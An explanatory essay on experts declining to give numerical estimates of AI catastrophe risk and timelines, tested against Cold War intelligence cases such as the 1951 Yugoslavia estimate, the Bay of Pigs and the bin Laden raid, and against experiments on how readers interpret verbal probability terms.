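# When experts decline to put numbers on AI risk and timelines

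## What it means to withhold a number

When a danger is serious and poorly understood, officials and the public usually ask the people who study it how likely it is and when it might come. In artificial intelligence, "p(doom)" is an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, and a "timeline" is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. Some experts and official panels give figures. Others withhold them, which means they decline, for whatever reason, to state a probability or a date when someone asks for one or a decision depends on it. The worry is that less-informed people will then supply the figures instead.

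An expert can say that nobody knows how to estimate AI risk sensibly and still give a kind of estimate by judging which numbers are reasonable. In a BBC interview in September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% p(doom) "not unreasonable" and then added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The economist Tim Harford reports both remarks, and endorses the second, in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), Hinton also told the BBC that it would be foolish to put the risk at only 1%.

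Geoffrey Hinton has for years sometimes given a number and sometimes declined to. In an earlier interview, transcribed in the forum post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity between "naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, and would add only that it was "not inconceivable". In 2024 he said that he actually thought the risk was above 50%, but that 10 to 20% took account of what everyone else he knew believed, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the campaign site If Anyone Builds It. By August 2026 he was telling CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess", as Axios reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

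### Four ways of withholding

The simplest way to withhold a number is to stay silent about the odds, as when an expert doesn't answer or a panel describes a danger at length without saying how likely it is. Hinton's "naught percent and 100 percent" amounts to silence, since the range excludes nothing. Silence is hard to study because an outsider can't tell whether an expert is keeping a figure back or never formed one.

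Experts can also give a verbal probability, a word or phrase in place of a number. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in July 2025 that he had no p(doom) figure because one "would imply a level of precision that is not there". In the same answer, which appears in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he called the risk "definitely non-zero" and probably non-negligible. His colleague Lila Ibrahim told Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, that "It's not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing. Taken literally, "not zero" covers both one in a billion and nine in ten, and the listener has to work out which the speaker had in mind. Hassabis concluded that the only rational course was "cautious optimism". That conclusion is much easier to reach if the chance of catastrophe is 1% than if it is 60%, so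 he seems to have relied on a rough magnitude that he did not state. A comparison narrows the range a little more. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls every guess a wild one but, as Axios notes, puts p(doom) well below the chance of a nuclear holocaust, which gives a ceiling to anyone who has a figure for nuclear war.

A third way to withhold a number is to list scenarios, or steps toward disaster, without giving odds. Yoshua Bengio, among the most cited researchers in AI, breaks the path to catastrophe into stages in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. Roughly, a sufficiently powerful AI has to exist; someone has to instruct it to do catastrophic harm, or instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned; and existing defences have to fail. He then asks the reader to assign the probabilities. If one reader answers 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, each assuming the earlier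 stages have happened, the overall probability is about 40%. Another reader who answers 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 gets 1%. Both readers followed Bengio's reasoning, but their results differ by a factor of forty because he left the probabilities to them.

Scenarios can be more useful than probabilities. Harford retells a story from the planning theorist Kees van der Heijden about a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but gave little thought to what kind of machine would deliver it. Even if the forecast was perfectly accurate, the company would not have learned from it that laptops were coming.

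Finally, an expert can give a range that leaves out the least understood part. This way of withholding a number is the easiest to mistake for an answer, because it includes numbers. For example, a surveyor might truthfully estimate that repairs to a house will cost £20,000 to £30,000, excluding the foundations, but a buyer who overlooks the exclusion will take £30,000 for the worst case.

### Why experts withhold

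One common reason for withholding a number is the lack of a track record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many expert forecasters were vague and that hardly anyone held them to account. His remedy, in Harford's summary, was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. This does not work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecast. Tetlock is now part of a project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, that tries to get around the problem by having AI systems forecast disasters of increasing size, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts for the smaller disasters within a few years. But a good record on accidents that kill a thousand people may not carry over to extinction, which might come about in a quite different way.

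Withholding a number also protects a forecaster's reputation. Nobody can prove a forecaster wrong for saying that a country "may soon" face a currency crisis, but critics can attack a specific figure. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed Hinton's figure in September 2026 with the words "All of his predictions have been wrong", which Constantin (2026) quotes in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic that month, wrote in a post carried by 凤凰网 that many executives and senior researchers word things carefully for the press to sound reasonable, and express fear in private. This is one departing employee's account and hard to check, but Hinton's admission that he quoted 10 to 20% while believing something above 50% is a first-hand example of the same pressure. Forecasts also win attention, so concern for reputation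 does not always favour silence. Harford recalls that Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising his successful predictions.

Experts also fear that their numbers will be misused. During the public argument about extinction odds in September 2026, Axios observed in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, while people outside hear it as they would hear a 10% chance of a plane crash. Huang called such predictions "hurtful" and said they could scare young people away from college (Scribner, *Enough predictions*, 2026). Hinton replied in October that he had not been predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and then said that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. That comparison invites the reading that worries more cautious colleagues, though it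 is fair if 10% means the same thing whatever evidence lies behind it.

The most fundamental of the usual reasons for withholding a number is that some experts believe there is no probability to report. Theorists speak of deep uncertainty when experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the outcomes. How far that justifies withholding a number depends on what one thinks a probability is.

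### What the numbers mean

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly someone expects an event, given what they know. A juror can be 0.8 sure of a defendant's guilt even though nobody can repeat the crime and count the outcomes. *Assessing Catastrophes*, a paper on rare disasters, likewise distinguishes curves that experts supply from their own knowledge, which express personal degrees of belief, from curves that analysts fit to historical data. If probability is subjective, "no probability exists" can only mean that the expert's probability is based on very little knowledge.

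The European Food Safety Authority, in its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, holds that all but the most standard assessments need expert judgements of probability for at least some uncertainties. It sets out procedures for eliciting these judgements, which include defining the question well, choosing suitable experts, reviewing the evidence, guarding against psychological bias and recording the reasoning. The precedent is limited because there is far more data on food safety than on AI catastrophe, but it shows that a public body can treat patchy evidence as a reason to elicit a number carefully.

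Likelihood is how probable someone judges an event to be, and confidence is how good the evidence for that judgement is. A forecaster might give a 50% chance of heads to a coin that has come up heads in half of a thousand tosses, and the same chance of winning to a tennis player when they know nothing about either player. They would have high confidence in the first figure and almost none in the second.

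In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn argues against p(doom) using the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the likelihood of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has one. The certainty of a star is 1/6, because only one side in six definitely has one. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides could also have stars. The roll is random, but most of the spread between these answers comes from ignorance about the hidden sides, and Lohn thinks that ignorance is the dominant kind of uncertainty in AI risk.

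He proposes that experts report three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that the event will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Dividing the first number by the sum of the first two gives a single probability, which is again 1/3.

 

That last step can lose a lot of information. Lohn takes a probability of 0.25 for extinction by 2100, the figure of a "concerned" group in one study. It could come from the triplet 0.25, 0.75 and 0, given by someone who claims to know a great deal and thinks catastrophe is mostly ruled out. It could equally come from 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, given by someone who knows next to nothing and can rule out almost nothing. A policymaker ought to treat those two people differently but can't tell them apart from "25%" alone. But Lohn's remedy is to ask experts for two more answers, so his argument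 gives little support to an expert who would rather give none.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Experts are often poorly calibrated. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, a study of threats to New Zealand bays, describes the usual failure, in which overconfident experts give ranges too narrow to contain the true value. Its before-and-after comparison suggests that group workshops can reduce the problem. Anyone who blames harm on a missing expert estimate therefore has to allow for how wrong that estimate might have been.

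False precision means stating a figure more exactly, or with more authority, than the evidence allows. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's p(doom) of 99.99%, which Axios lists, may be an example. It is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish it from 99.9%, yet the two figures differ tenfold in the chance of survival. Round numbers can also be falsely precise. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone would take them seriously if they forecast an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. People would first demand evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think people debating AI risk have forgotten to do so, because a risk expressed as a number seems more valid than one expressed in words, even when the number is a guess. On this account, saying "10%, and that's my gut feeling" is fairly honest, but the figure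 becomes misleading when someone repeats it without the caveat.

### The replacement claim and how to test it

The replacement claim holds that when experts withhold a number, less-informed people supply one and it gets used. It is easy to believe and easy to illustrate with a well-chosen anecdote, so each case in the sections that follow faces the same four questions:

1. Did experts withhold a number that they could have given?
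2. Did someone else supply one?
3. Did that person know less?
4. Was the substitute used in a way that an expert figure would have prevented?

Ibrahim's interview is only a partial example. She declined to go beyond "not zero", though presumably she could have offered a guess. Royle then gave readers two other figures, Hinton's 10 to 20% and a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. So readers got other people's numbers instead of hers. But Hinton and Amodei hardly know less about AI than Ibrahim does, so the example fails on the third question.

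When an expert withholds a number, the substitute may come from a superforecaster, a generalist picked for accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. A superforecaster may know much less about AI than a laboratory scientist but more about turning limited evidence into odds. The substitute may also come from an AI. By Harford's account, the AI forecasters in Tetlock's project put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. It isn't obvious how their knowledge compares with that of a scientist or a superforecaster.

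The fourth question is the hardest to answer because it concerns something that did not happen. To answer yes, one must assume that the substitute affected a decision, that the experts' figure would have been noticeably different, that the decision-makers would have heard it and preferred it, and that they would then have acted differently. Records are sometimes enough to check the first assumption. The rest are guesses, and they can be wrong for ordinary reasons. For example, an official who wants a frightening or soothing number may keep using it even after seeing the expert's figure. The best evidence comes from comparisons, such as an institution before and after it changed its practice, or an experiment that gives some people odds and others words.

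Cases in which experts gave a number that misled people have to count equally. Someone who collects only cases in which experts gave no number and trouble followed will find support for the replacement claim no matter how often published figures also cause trouble. Hinton's own figure is a small example, since readers of three reports came away with different ideas of what it referred to. Royle reports his 10 to 20% as the odds of human extinction within three decades, Constantin as the chance that AI wipes out humanity "in the coming decades", and Scribner as the chance that it causes societal collapse. Those are different events with different deadlines, and a society can collapse without anything close to extinction.

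## United States intelligence estimates in words and in odds, 1951 to 2011

American intelligence analysts have argued since the early 1950s about whether to put odds on their forecasts. Several people involved later revealed their private figures, so the four questions are easier to answer here than in most fields.

### A "serious possibility" of invasion, 1951

Yugoslavia's communist government broke with Moscow in 1948, and by 1951 officials in Washington feared that the Soviet Union would send the armies of its satellite states, such as Hungary and Bulgaria, to force the country back into the Soviet bloc. That March the intelligence agencies issued NIE 29-51, *Probability of an Invasion of Yugoslavia in 1951*. National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) are forecasts that the agencies agree on jointly for senior policymakers. NIE 29-51 gave no numerical probability. It stated that the agencies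 could not determine what the Kremlin would do, but that an attack in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility".

Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, the CIA panel responsible for the text. His 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* is the main source for what happened next. A few days after the estimate came out, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds "serious possibility" stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow Board members what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the wording. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

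The disagreement inside the Board shook Kent more than the misunderstanding with the reader. Suppose sending arms to Yugoslavia made sense only if the chance of an attack was above one in three. A Board member who put the chance at 20% and another who put it at 80% would have wanted opposite policies, yet both had approved the same sentence. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the Board had spent five months only seeming to agree.

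A January draft of the CIA's *NIE-29* said that Hungary and Bulgaria had built up their ground forces to 258,000, so the satellites could now attack successfully, and it called such an attack a "serious possibility". Another CIA draft concluded only that the possibility "cannot be overlooked", based on the same build-up. Troop numbers are evidence of what an army can do, but whether Stalin would order an attack was a separate question, and both phrases left it open.

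The episode supports the replacement claim on the first three questions. The Board members could have given numbers, since each did when Kent asked. The planning staff supplied their own without noticing, and they presumably knew less about the Soviet bloc than the twenty or so specialists behind the estimate. But Kent mentions no decision that depended on the misreading, and it isn't clear which expert figure would have corrected it. If the Board had published its full spread of 20 to 80%, the planners could have kept their low number. The invasion never came, which fits a low number a little better than Kent's 65%, though one outcome can't show much. The clearest loss came at the drafting stage, before any outsider read the text. If someone had asked for odds then, the Board would have found its disagreement while it could still argue about it. Six weeks later the agencies reviewed the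 estimate and repeated the phrase.

### Kent's table and the "poets"

Kent and a fellow Board member, the lawyer Max Foster, set out to define the words. They began with 11 phrases that seemed to differ in strength and attached odds to each, but soon realized that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and allowed only five levels of probability between impossibility and certainty.

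| Kent's phrase | Chance of the event | Range this implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

On this scale Kent's 65% for Yugoslavia would have been "probable", though only just.

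Kent reserved the word "possible" for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds the analysts could not estimate. He wanted them to use it without modifiers, which ruled out "just possible", "distinctly possible" and "serious possibility". Analysts could still withhold a probability under this rule, but readers would know that they had done so. Kent also saw a problem in the lower half of his own table. A 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but "improbable" will probably strike the reader as more negative than the writer intends.

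Some of Kent's colleagues resisted. He called them "poets", with some disapproval, and counted himself among the "mathematicians". The poets believed that writing about speculative matters could convey only a general sense, and one of them accused Kent of giving language "a bogus precision". Their best argument was that many readers are poets too, and will miss an exact meaning however hard the writer tries to convey it. Kent accepted this and deplored it. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion piece to Kent's essay, Wark reports a survey that gives the argument some support. Respondents generally agreed on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but disagreed much more about other expressions. This is a problem for Kent's table, because a definition helps only readers who know and remember it. But it does not justify leaving the words undefined, and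 a plain percentage would avoid the problem.

Kent never got the table printed in the back of every NIE. Some colleagues pinned it to their walls, and a good many laughed at it. CIA editors later wrote in a headnote to the essay that Kent's efforts to quantify such judgements "did not prevail".

The essay also contains the replacement claim, made as a threat. Analysts sometimes wanted to tell a policymaker that something was impossible to estimate, such as the number and performance of China's long-range missiles several years ahead. By Kent's account, the policymaker would answer that he needed the data for his planning, and that it would be a pity to have to go to others "who know far less". The analysts usually gave in, but they called the result "intelligence assumptions for planning" instead of an estimate, gave ranges, and explained where their evidence stopped. Once, they had to produce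 tables of how a country might divide a future stockpile of fissionable material among weapons that did not yet exist. They feared that someone would separate the tables from the cautionary text, so they overprinted the tables in red with an order not to use them without it.

This is weak evidence for the replacement claim, because Kent describes a standard bluff but never a policymaker who carried it out. It does show that experienced analysts believed the threat enough to change what they did. Their red ink was an attempt to avoid two harms that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff warns experts about in *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology that cites Kent's essay. He argues that experts' knowledge can do harm if they express it so hesitantly that overstated claims push it aside, or if it makes people too confident.

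### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs, 1961

In 1960 the CIA began training Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, he asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the armed services, to evaluate the agency's invasion plan, which then called for a landing near the city of Trinidad. A committee under Brigadier General David Gray did the evaluation. According to *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, a Harvard teaching case (Bates and Rosenbloom 1998), the committee was somewhat pessimistic, and the Chiefs toned down its doubts. The Chiefs saw the operation as the CIA's and thought it impertinent to offer opinions that nobody had specifically requested.

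On 3 February the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, a list of seventeen conclusions. In the last, they wrote that despite its shortcomings the plan "has a fair chance of ultimate success". Supply arrangements were marginal at best and would fail against moderate, determined resistance. The Chiefs had only second- and third-hand information about the exiles' fighting ability. Without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead. In an annex the Chiefs assessed the plan's objectives separately. They expected the force to land successfully and, if driven off the beach, to join the guerrillas inland. They used "fair chance" for the remaining objective, holding the beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and spark uprisings across the country. The Chiefs gave no odds anywhere in the paper,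 though a careful reader could have worked out that "fair" described the objective they were least sure of.

*War and Chance*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2019), collects what the people involved later said they had understood. About fifteen years afterwards, Gray told the historian Peter Wyden that the Chiefs had put the odds of success at roughly three in ten, and he was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures. He had expected people to take "fair" to mean "not too good", much as a C is a fair grade. McNamara recalled reading it in much the same way. David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, said he had thought the plan should accomplish its mission. Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan, and later complained that they "had just sat there nodding, saying it would work".

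Supporters of the invasion used the ambiguity. Friedman notes that they repeatedly cited the "fair chance" in briefing papers. Two weeks after the Chiefs' paper, Richard Bissell, who ran the project at the CIA, wrote in a memorandum that the exile force had a "good chance" of overthrowing Castro or at least causing a damaging civil war, according to the A-Mark Foundation. In April Bissell told the president's brother Robert that the chances of success were about two in three. That is more than double Gray's three in ten, but a listener who heard only "fair" and "good" could think that the Chiefs and the CIA agreed.

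Bissell is an imperfect example of a less-informed substitute. He knew more than the Chiefs did about the exile force, though less about amphibious landings, and he was promoting the plan. His figure also came late. That same week, Robert Kennedy told Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide who was still objecting, that the president had made up his mind. The more important substitute was the favourable meaning that the president and others had unknowingly read into "fair".

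Officers did produce one number before the landing, but it had little effect. Bates and Rosenbloom report that a team sent by the Chiefs to inspect the training camps in late February put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15, and warned that the operation would fail without surprise. Together, these judgements imply a chance of success of at most about 15%, half of Gray's figure. The Chiefs apparently did not think the danger serious, and told the president that the plan "could be expected to achieve initial success".

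The best reason to think that the wording did harm is that "three in ten" would have been much harder to quote as an endorsement. But there are also good reasons to doubt that the number would have stopped Kennedy. In mid-March, the CIA moved the site about 100 miles west to the Bay of Pigs because Kennedy wanted a quieter landing. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, the Chiefs judged the new plan "feasible" but less promising than the old one, so even an exact figure from February would have applied to a plan that no longer existed. McNamara had understood that the plan was unlikely to work and backed it anyway because he thought it was the best opportunity the United States would get.

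Kennedy also seems to have misjudged what failure would mean. In April he was still saying that if things went badly the men could "melt into the mountains" and fight on as guerrillas. That had been plausible at Trinidad, but the Bay of Pigs was surrounded by swamp, and the mountains were eighty miles away. According to the State Department summary, Bissell told him on 29 March that the force would have to be withdrawn, so it is unclear why he still believed this. A 30% chance of success may be worth taking if failure would do little harm, but it is a very different gamble if failure means losing most of 1,400 men. Even an exact probability of success would not have shown Kennedy which gamble he was taking.

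Kennedy lost most of his remaining doubts on 13 April, when Jack Hawkins, a Marine colonel, cabled that he shared the exile officers' confidence that they would win. Three days later Kennedy called off a second air strike against Castro's planes. The invasion collapsed within days. The cancelled strike might have changed the result, so the defeat does not show that Gray's estimate of a three in ten chance of success was accurate.

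Hindsight affects the testimony as well. Gray gave his figure after a notorious failure, when a low number made him look better. Kennedy wondered why nobody had warned him, but Schlesinger had opposed the plan in writing, and Senator William Fulbright had given him a memorandum saying that the exiles might meet resistance they could not overcome. In a review of *War and Chance*, Heard (2019), the pen name of a CIA analyst, warns that policymakers remember their own history to their advantage, which weakens Friedman's use of presidents' complaints as evidence for numbers. However, an official inquiry in 1961, which did not rely on Kennedy's memory alone, reached a similar conclusion about the Chiefs, finding that they had given the impression of approving the Bay of Pigs plan despite their reservations.

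The episode is still the stronger of the two Cold War cases for the replacement claim. If Gray remembered correctly, the Chiefs had a number and withheld it, and a president who knew far less about amphibious warfare assumed better odds. Advocates then used the phrase in the debate that led to the landing. It is plausible, but not established, that disclosing the number would have prevented the landing.

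### Odds on Osama bin Laden, 2011

Fifty years later, President Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. CIA analysts had found links between the compound and al-Qaeda, and a tall man lived there who never went out. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) compiles the answers from published accounts. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most people seemed to put the probability at about 80%, while a "Red Team" of analysts told to argue the sceptical case put it at 30 or 40%.

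Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and reportedly concluded that the odds were about 50-50. In a radio interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman said that by calling it a coin flip, the president had given the most weight to the least credible estimates. The economist John Kay disputes that reading in *The Point Of Probabilities*. He argues that Obama was saying he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. If Kay is right, Obama used "50-50" to mean "we don't know", as people often do, and not as an estimate.

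Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the numbers could have been sensibly combined into one. Suppose two urns look the same, but 40% of the marbles in one are red and 80% of those in the other are. If someone picks an urn at random and draws a marble, the chance of red is the average of the two, 60%. Someone who finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally credible is in the same position, and contradicts themselves if they act on any figure but 60%. If they find the higher estimate twice as credible, it gets two-thirds of the weight, and the combined figure is 67%.

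The four Abbottabad estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% have a plain average of 69%. The Red Team's estimate probably deserves less weight, since its members were under orders to doubt, and the average without it is 78%. To reach 50%, Obama would have had to give the Red Team's 40% nearly three-quarters of the weight.

Averaging works only if the advisers have seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start by giving war a 5% chance. One learns that the suspected aggressor is secretly importing arms, and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises, and moves to 40%. A president who averages them gets 35%, but anyone who knew both facts would give a higher estimate than either analyst. If the two clues are independent, both when war is coming and when it isn't, the chance is about 84% by Bayes' rule. In the Abbottabad case averaging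 seems fair, because Morell said everyone was looking at the same intelligence. He attributed the differences in their estimates to past experience. His own included the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which had made him wary of building on partial evidence.

The advisers' other difficulty was that their spread of figures mixed up likelihood with confidence. A president who hears "somewhere between 40 and 95%" learns that the evidence is incomplete, but he can't tell whether he should wait for more of it. Friedman and Zeckhauser would give him a single likelihood and then, as a separate matter, the estimate's "responsiveness", meaning how far it might move if he waited. They work through three invented situations in which the chance that bin Laden is in the compound is 70% today:

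- Analysts have run out of ways to learn more. In a month their figure is equally likely to be 60, 70 or 80%.
- Some evidence is on its way. There is a 75% chance that the figure will rise to 80%, a 20% chance that it will fall to 50%, and a 5% chance of learning that he is definitely not there.
- Decisive evidence may be on its way. There is a 35% chance of confirming that he is there and a 15% chance of ruling it out, and otherwise the figure stays at 70%.

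In each case the possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 70%, because an analyst who expects the estimate to rise next month should raise it now. The three situations call for different decisions, even though "low confidence" could describe any of them. Waiting gains almost nothing in the first, but in the last it may be worth the risk that bin Laden notices the surveillance and flees, because there is an even chance of certainty within a month.

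The proposal has weaknesses. Analysts who know their figures will be averaged have a reason to exaggerate, and Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that the team leader's 95% may have been partly an attempt to sway the president. They answer that colleagues can notice this and give such figures less weight, which puts a lot of trust in colleagues. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, objected to the whole exercise and later called the percentages "not particularly meaningful" because they were all subjective judgement. The numbers did come from subjective judgement, but Obama still had to judge whether the chance was high enough to send soldiers into Pakistan, and refusing to quantify that judgement would not have made it less subjective. Heard objects that it is easy to correct a president from the pages of a university press, and that real decisions also depend on politics,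 existing commitments and rivalry between agencies.

The case fails the first of the four questions because the experts did not withhold their numbers. But if Friedman and Zeckhauser read Obama correctly, the other part of the pattern still appeared. Obama, who perhaps knew less about the raw intelligence than anyone else in the room, set the experts' numbers aside and used his own. This did no visible harm. He ordered the raid, American forces found and killed bin Laden in the compound, and a president willing to act at 50% would also have acted at 69%. If he had required, say, a 60% chance before ordering the raid, the same substitution would have prevented it.

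### The official scale

For the rest of the twentieth century the poets mostly had their way. Heard dates the change to 2007, when common standards for analysis came in across the US agencies and official lists of probability words began to spread. An NIE on Iran that year came with a scale of seven terms, running from "remote" to "almost certainly", but with no percentages attached. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, added percentages in January 2015, when it revised Intelligence Community Directive 203, its standards for analytic writing. The directive offers two sets of terms:

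| Term | Alternative | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Under the directive, analysts should not mix the two sets without a disclaimer, or put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A technical amendment in December 2022 left the directive and its scale in force.

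Neither "serious possibility" nor "fair chance" is on the list. Choosing a term from it would have forced the Board members of 1951 to find out that some of them thought an attack unlikely and others thought it likely. The White House would have received Gray's three in ten as "unlikely", a word that the CIA could hardly have quoted in the plan's favour. The list would have helped Obama less, because his advisers' figures ran from "unlikely" to "almost certain" and definitions don't show how much weight each figure deserves. Readers also have to know which list applies, since the United Nations climate panel uses "likely" for any probability of at least 66%.

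Bands also lose information. "Likely" covers both 56% and 79%, and the loss can be much greater for small probabilities. Friedman and Zeckhauser complained that "remote" on the 2007 scale could mean one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a million. The later percentages rule out one in ten, but the lowest band stops at 1%, so an analyst who believes the chance of a nuclear attack is one in ten thousand has no term for it. Friedman wants analysts to give single percentages instead, partly because of experiments with national security professionals. Heard thinks only the keenest advocates of numbers would ask for that, though he hopes analysts will at least stop recoiling from the idea.

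## Experiments on verbal odds, numerical odds and confident advisers

Experimenters can give some people odds in words and others the same odds in numbers, then compare what they understand and choose. This is the next best thing to rerunning 1961 with "three in ten" in place of "a fair chance". Most of this work comes from climate science and national security, and each experiment tests only one step in the replacement claim.

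### How readers turn words into numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines its probability words in a table. "Very likely" means above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers interpret the words that way. In the study, 223 people at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the panel's table with a click. Two more groups saw a range printed beside each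 word, either the panel's own or a narrower one.

Among participants with no numbers in the text, 53% of the readings fell outside the panel's definitions, and the errors tended towards 50%. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The median reading was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", which suggests that the "very" made no difference to many readers. Letting participants consult the table helped only a little. Printing the range in the sentence cut the wrong readings to 41% and lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17%, which was still outside the printed range. Awkward wording may explain part of this. To balance the set, the experimenters had rewritten one sentence with a confusing double negative, saying it was very unlikely that heat waves and other extremes "will not continue to become more frequent".

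Budescu and others later repeated the experiment in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples, and in every sample the public placed the words nearer to 50% than the panel intended. According to Fordham University, most people put "very likely" at around 70%, and printing the numbers doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme words. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that even then, only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the definitions. Budescu told them that some respondents' own views of the event may have influenced their estimates of what the authors meant. If he is right, someone who finds the idea of an AI catastrophe absurd might mentally lower an expert's figure even when it is printed.

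These experiments bear on whether other people supply a number when experts don't. Readers who were given only a word did supply one. They knew less than the climate scientists, and their numbers were wrong in a predictable direction. But the experimenters had asked them for a number. Someone who reads "very likely" in a newspaper may never form one, and no participant had to make a decision based on their answer.

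An institution can change its definitions to suit its readers instead of changing the text. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built lists of terms from the meanings people already give them, and found that readers understood these better than the official lists of the IPCC and of American and British intelligence. In Budescu's account of the climate test, the researchers set the new boundaries using American responses and tried them on Australian and British ones. About 40% of readings matched the new definitions, while 26% matched the IPCC's. But people use "very likely" loosely, so a definition that suits them has to cover a wider range of probabilities, and a careful reader then learns less from the phrase.

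Giving a probability as numbers alone may work as well as giving both words and numbers. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, showed 1,202 adults in the United States and Canada an invented intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians. The report forecast that half of them would survive, or that half would die, and gave the probability as a word from NATO's official scale, as a range such as 60 to 90%, or as both. All the participants had first seen the scale, although some of those who got only the word saw a version without the numbers. On three measures, the range alone conveyed the intended probability as well as the word and range together, and both did better than the word alone. People who saw a range were also less likely to answer 50%, which often means "no idea", as Kay thought it did when Obama said it. Wintle,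 Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar online experiment with 924 people, using the terms of Directive 203, and also found that adding a range in brackets improved on the word alone.

Putting a word before a number can lead people to misread the number. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments by Jenkins and colleagues on the phrases "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely [20% chance]" and "20% chance [unlikely]". When "unlikely" stood alone or came first, people tended to pick outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it, as if the word meant that the thing would not happen. They did not do this when the number came first or stood alone. Readers in the climate experiments put "unlikely" too high, but they were given a different task. People say about a third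 when asked what probability the word is meant to convey, but when asked for an example of something unlikely, they think of something that never happens. So an expert who calls a catastrophe "unlikely" can't know whether listeners will take the risk to be higher or lower than intended.

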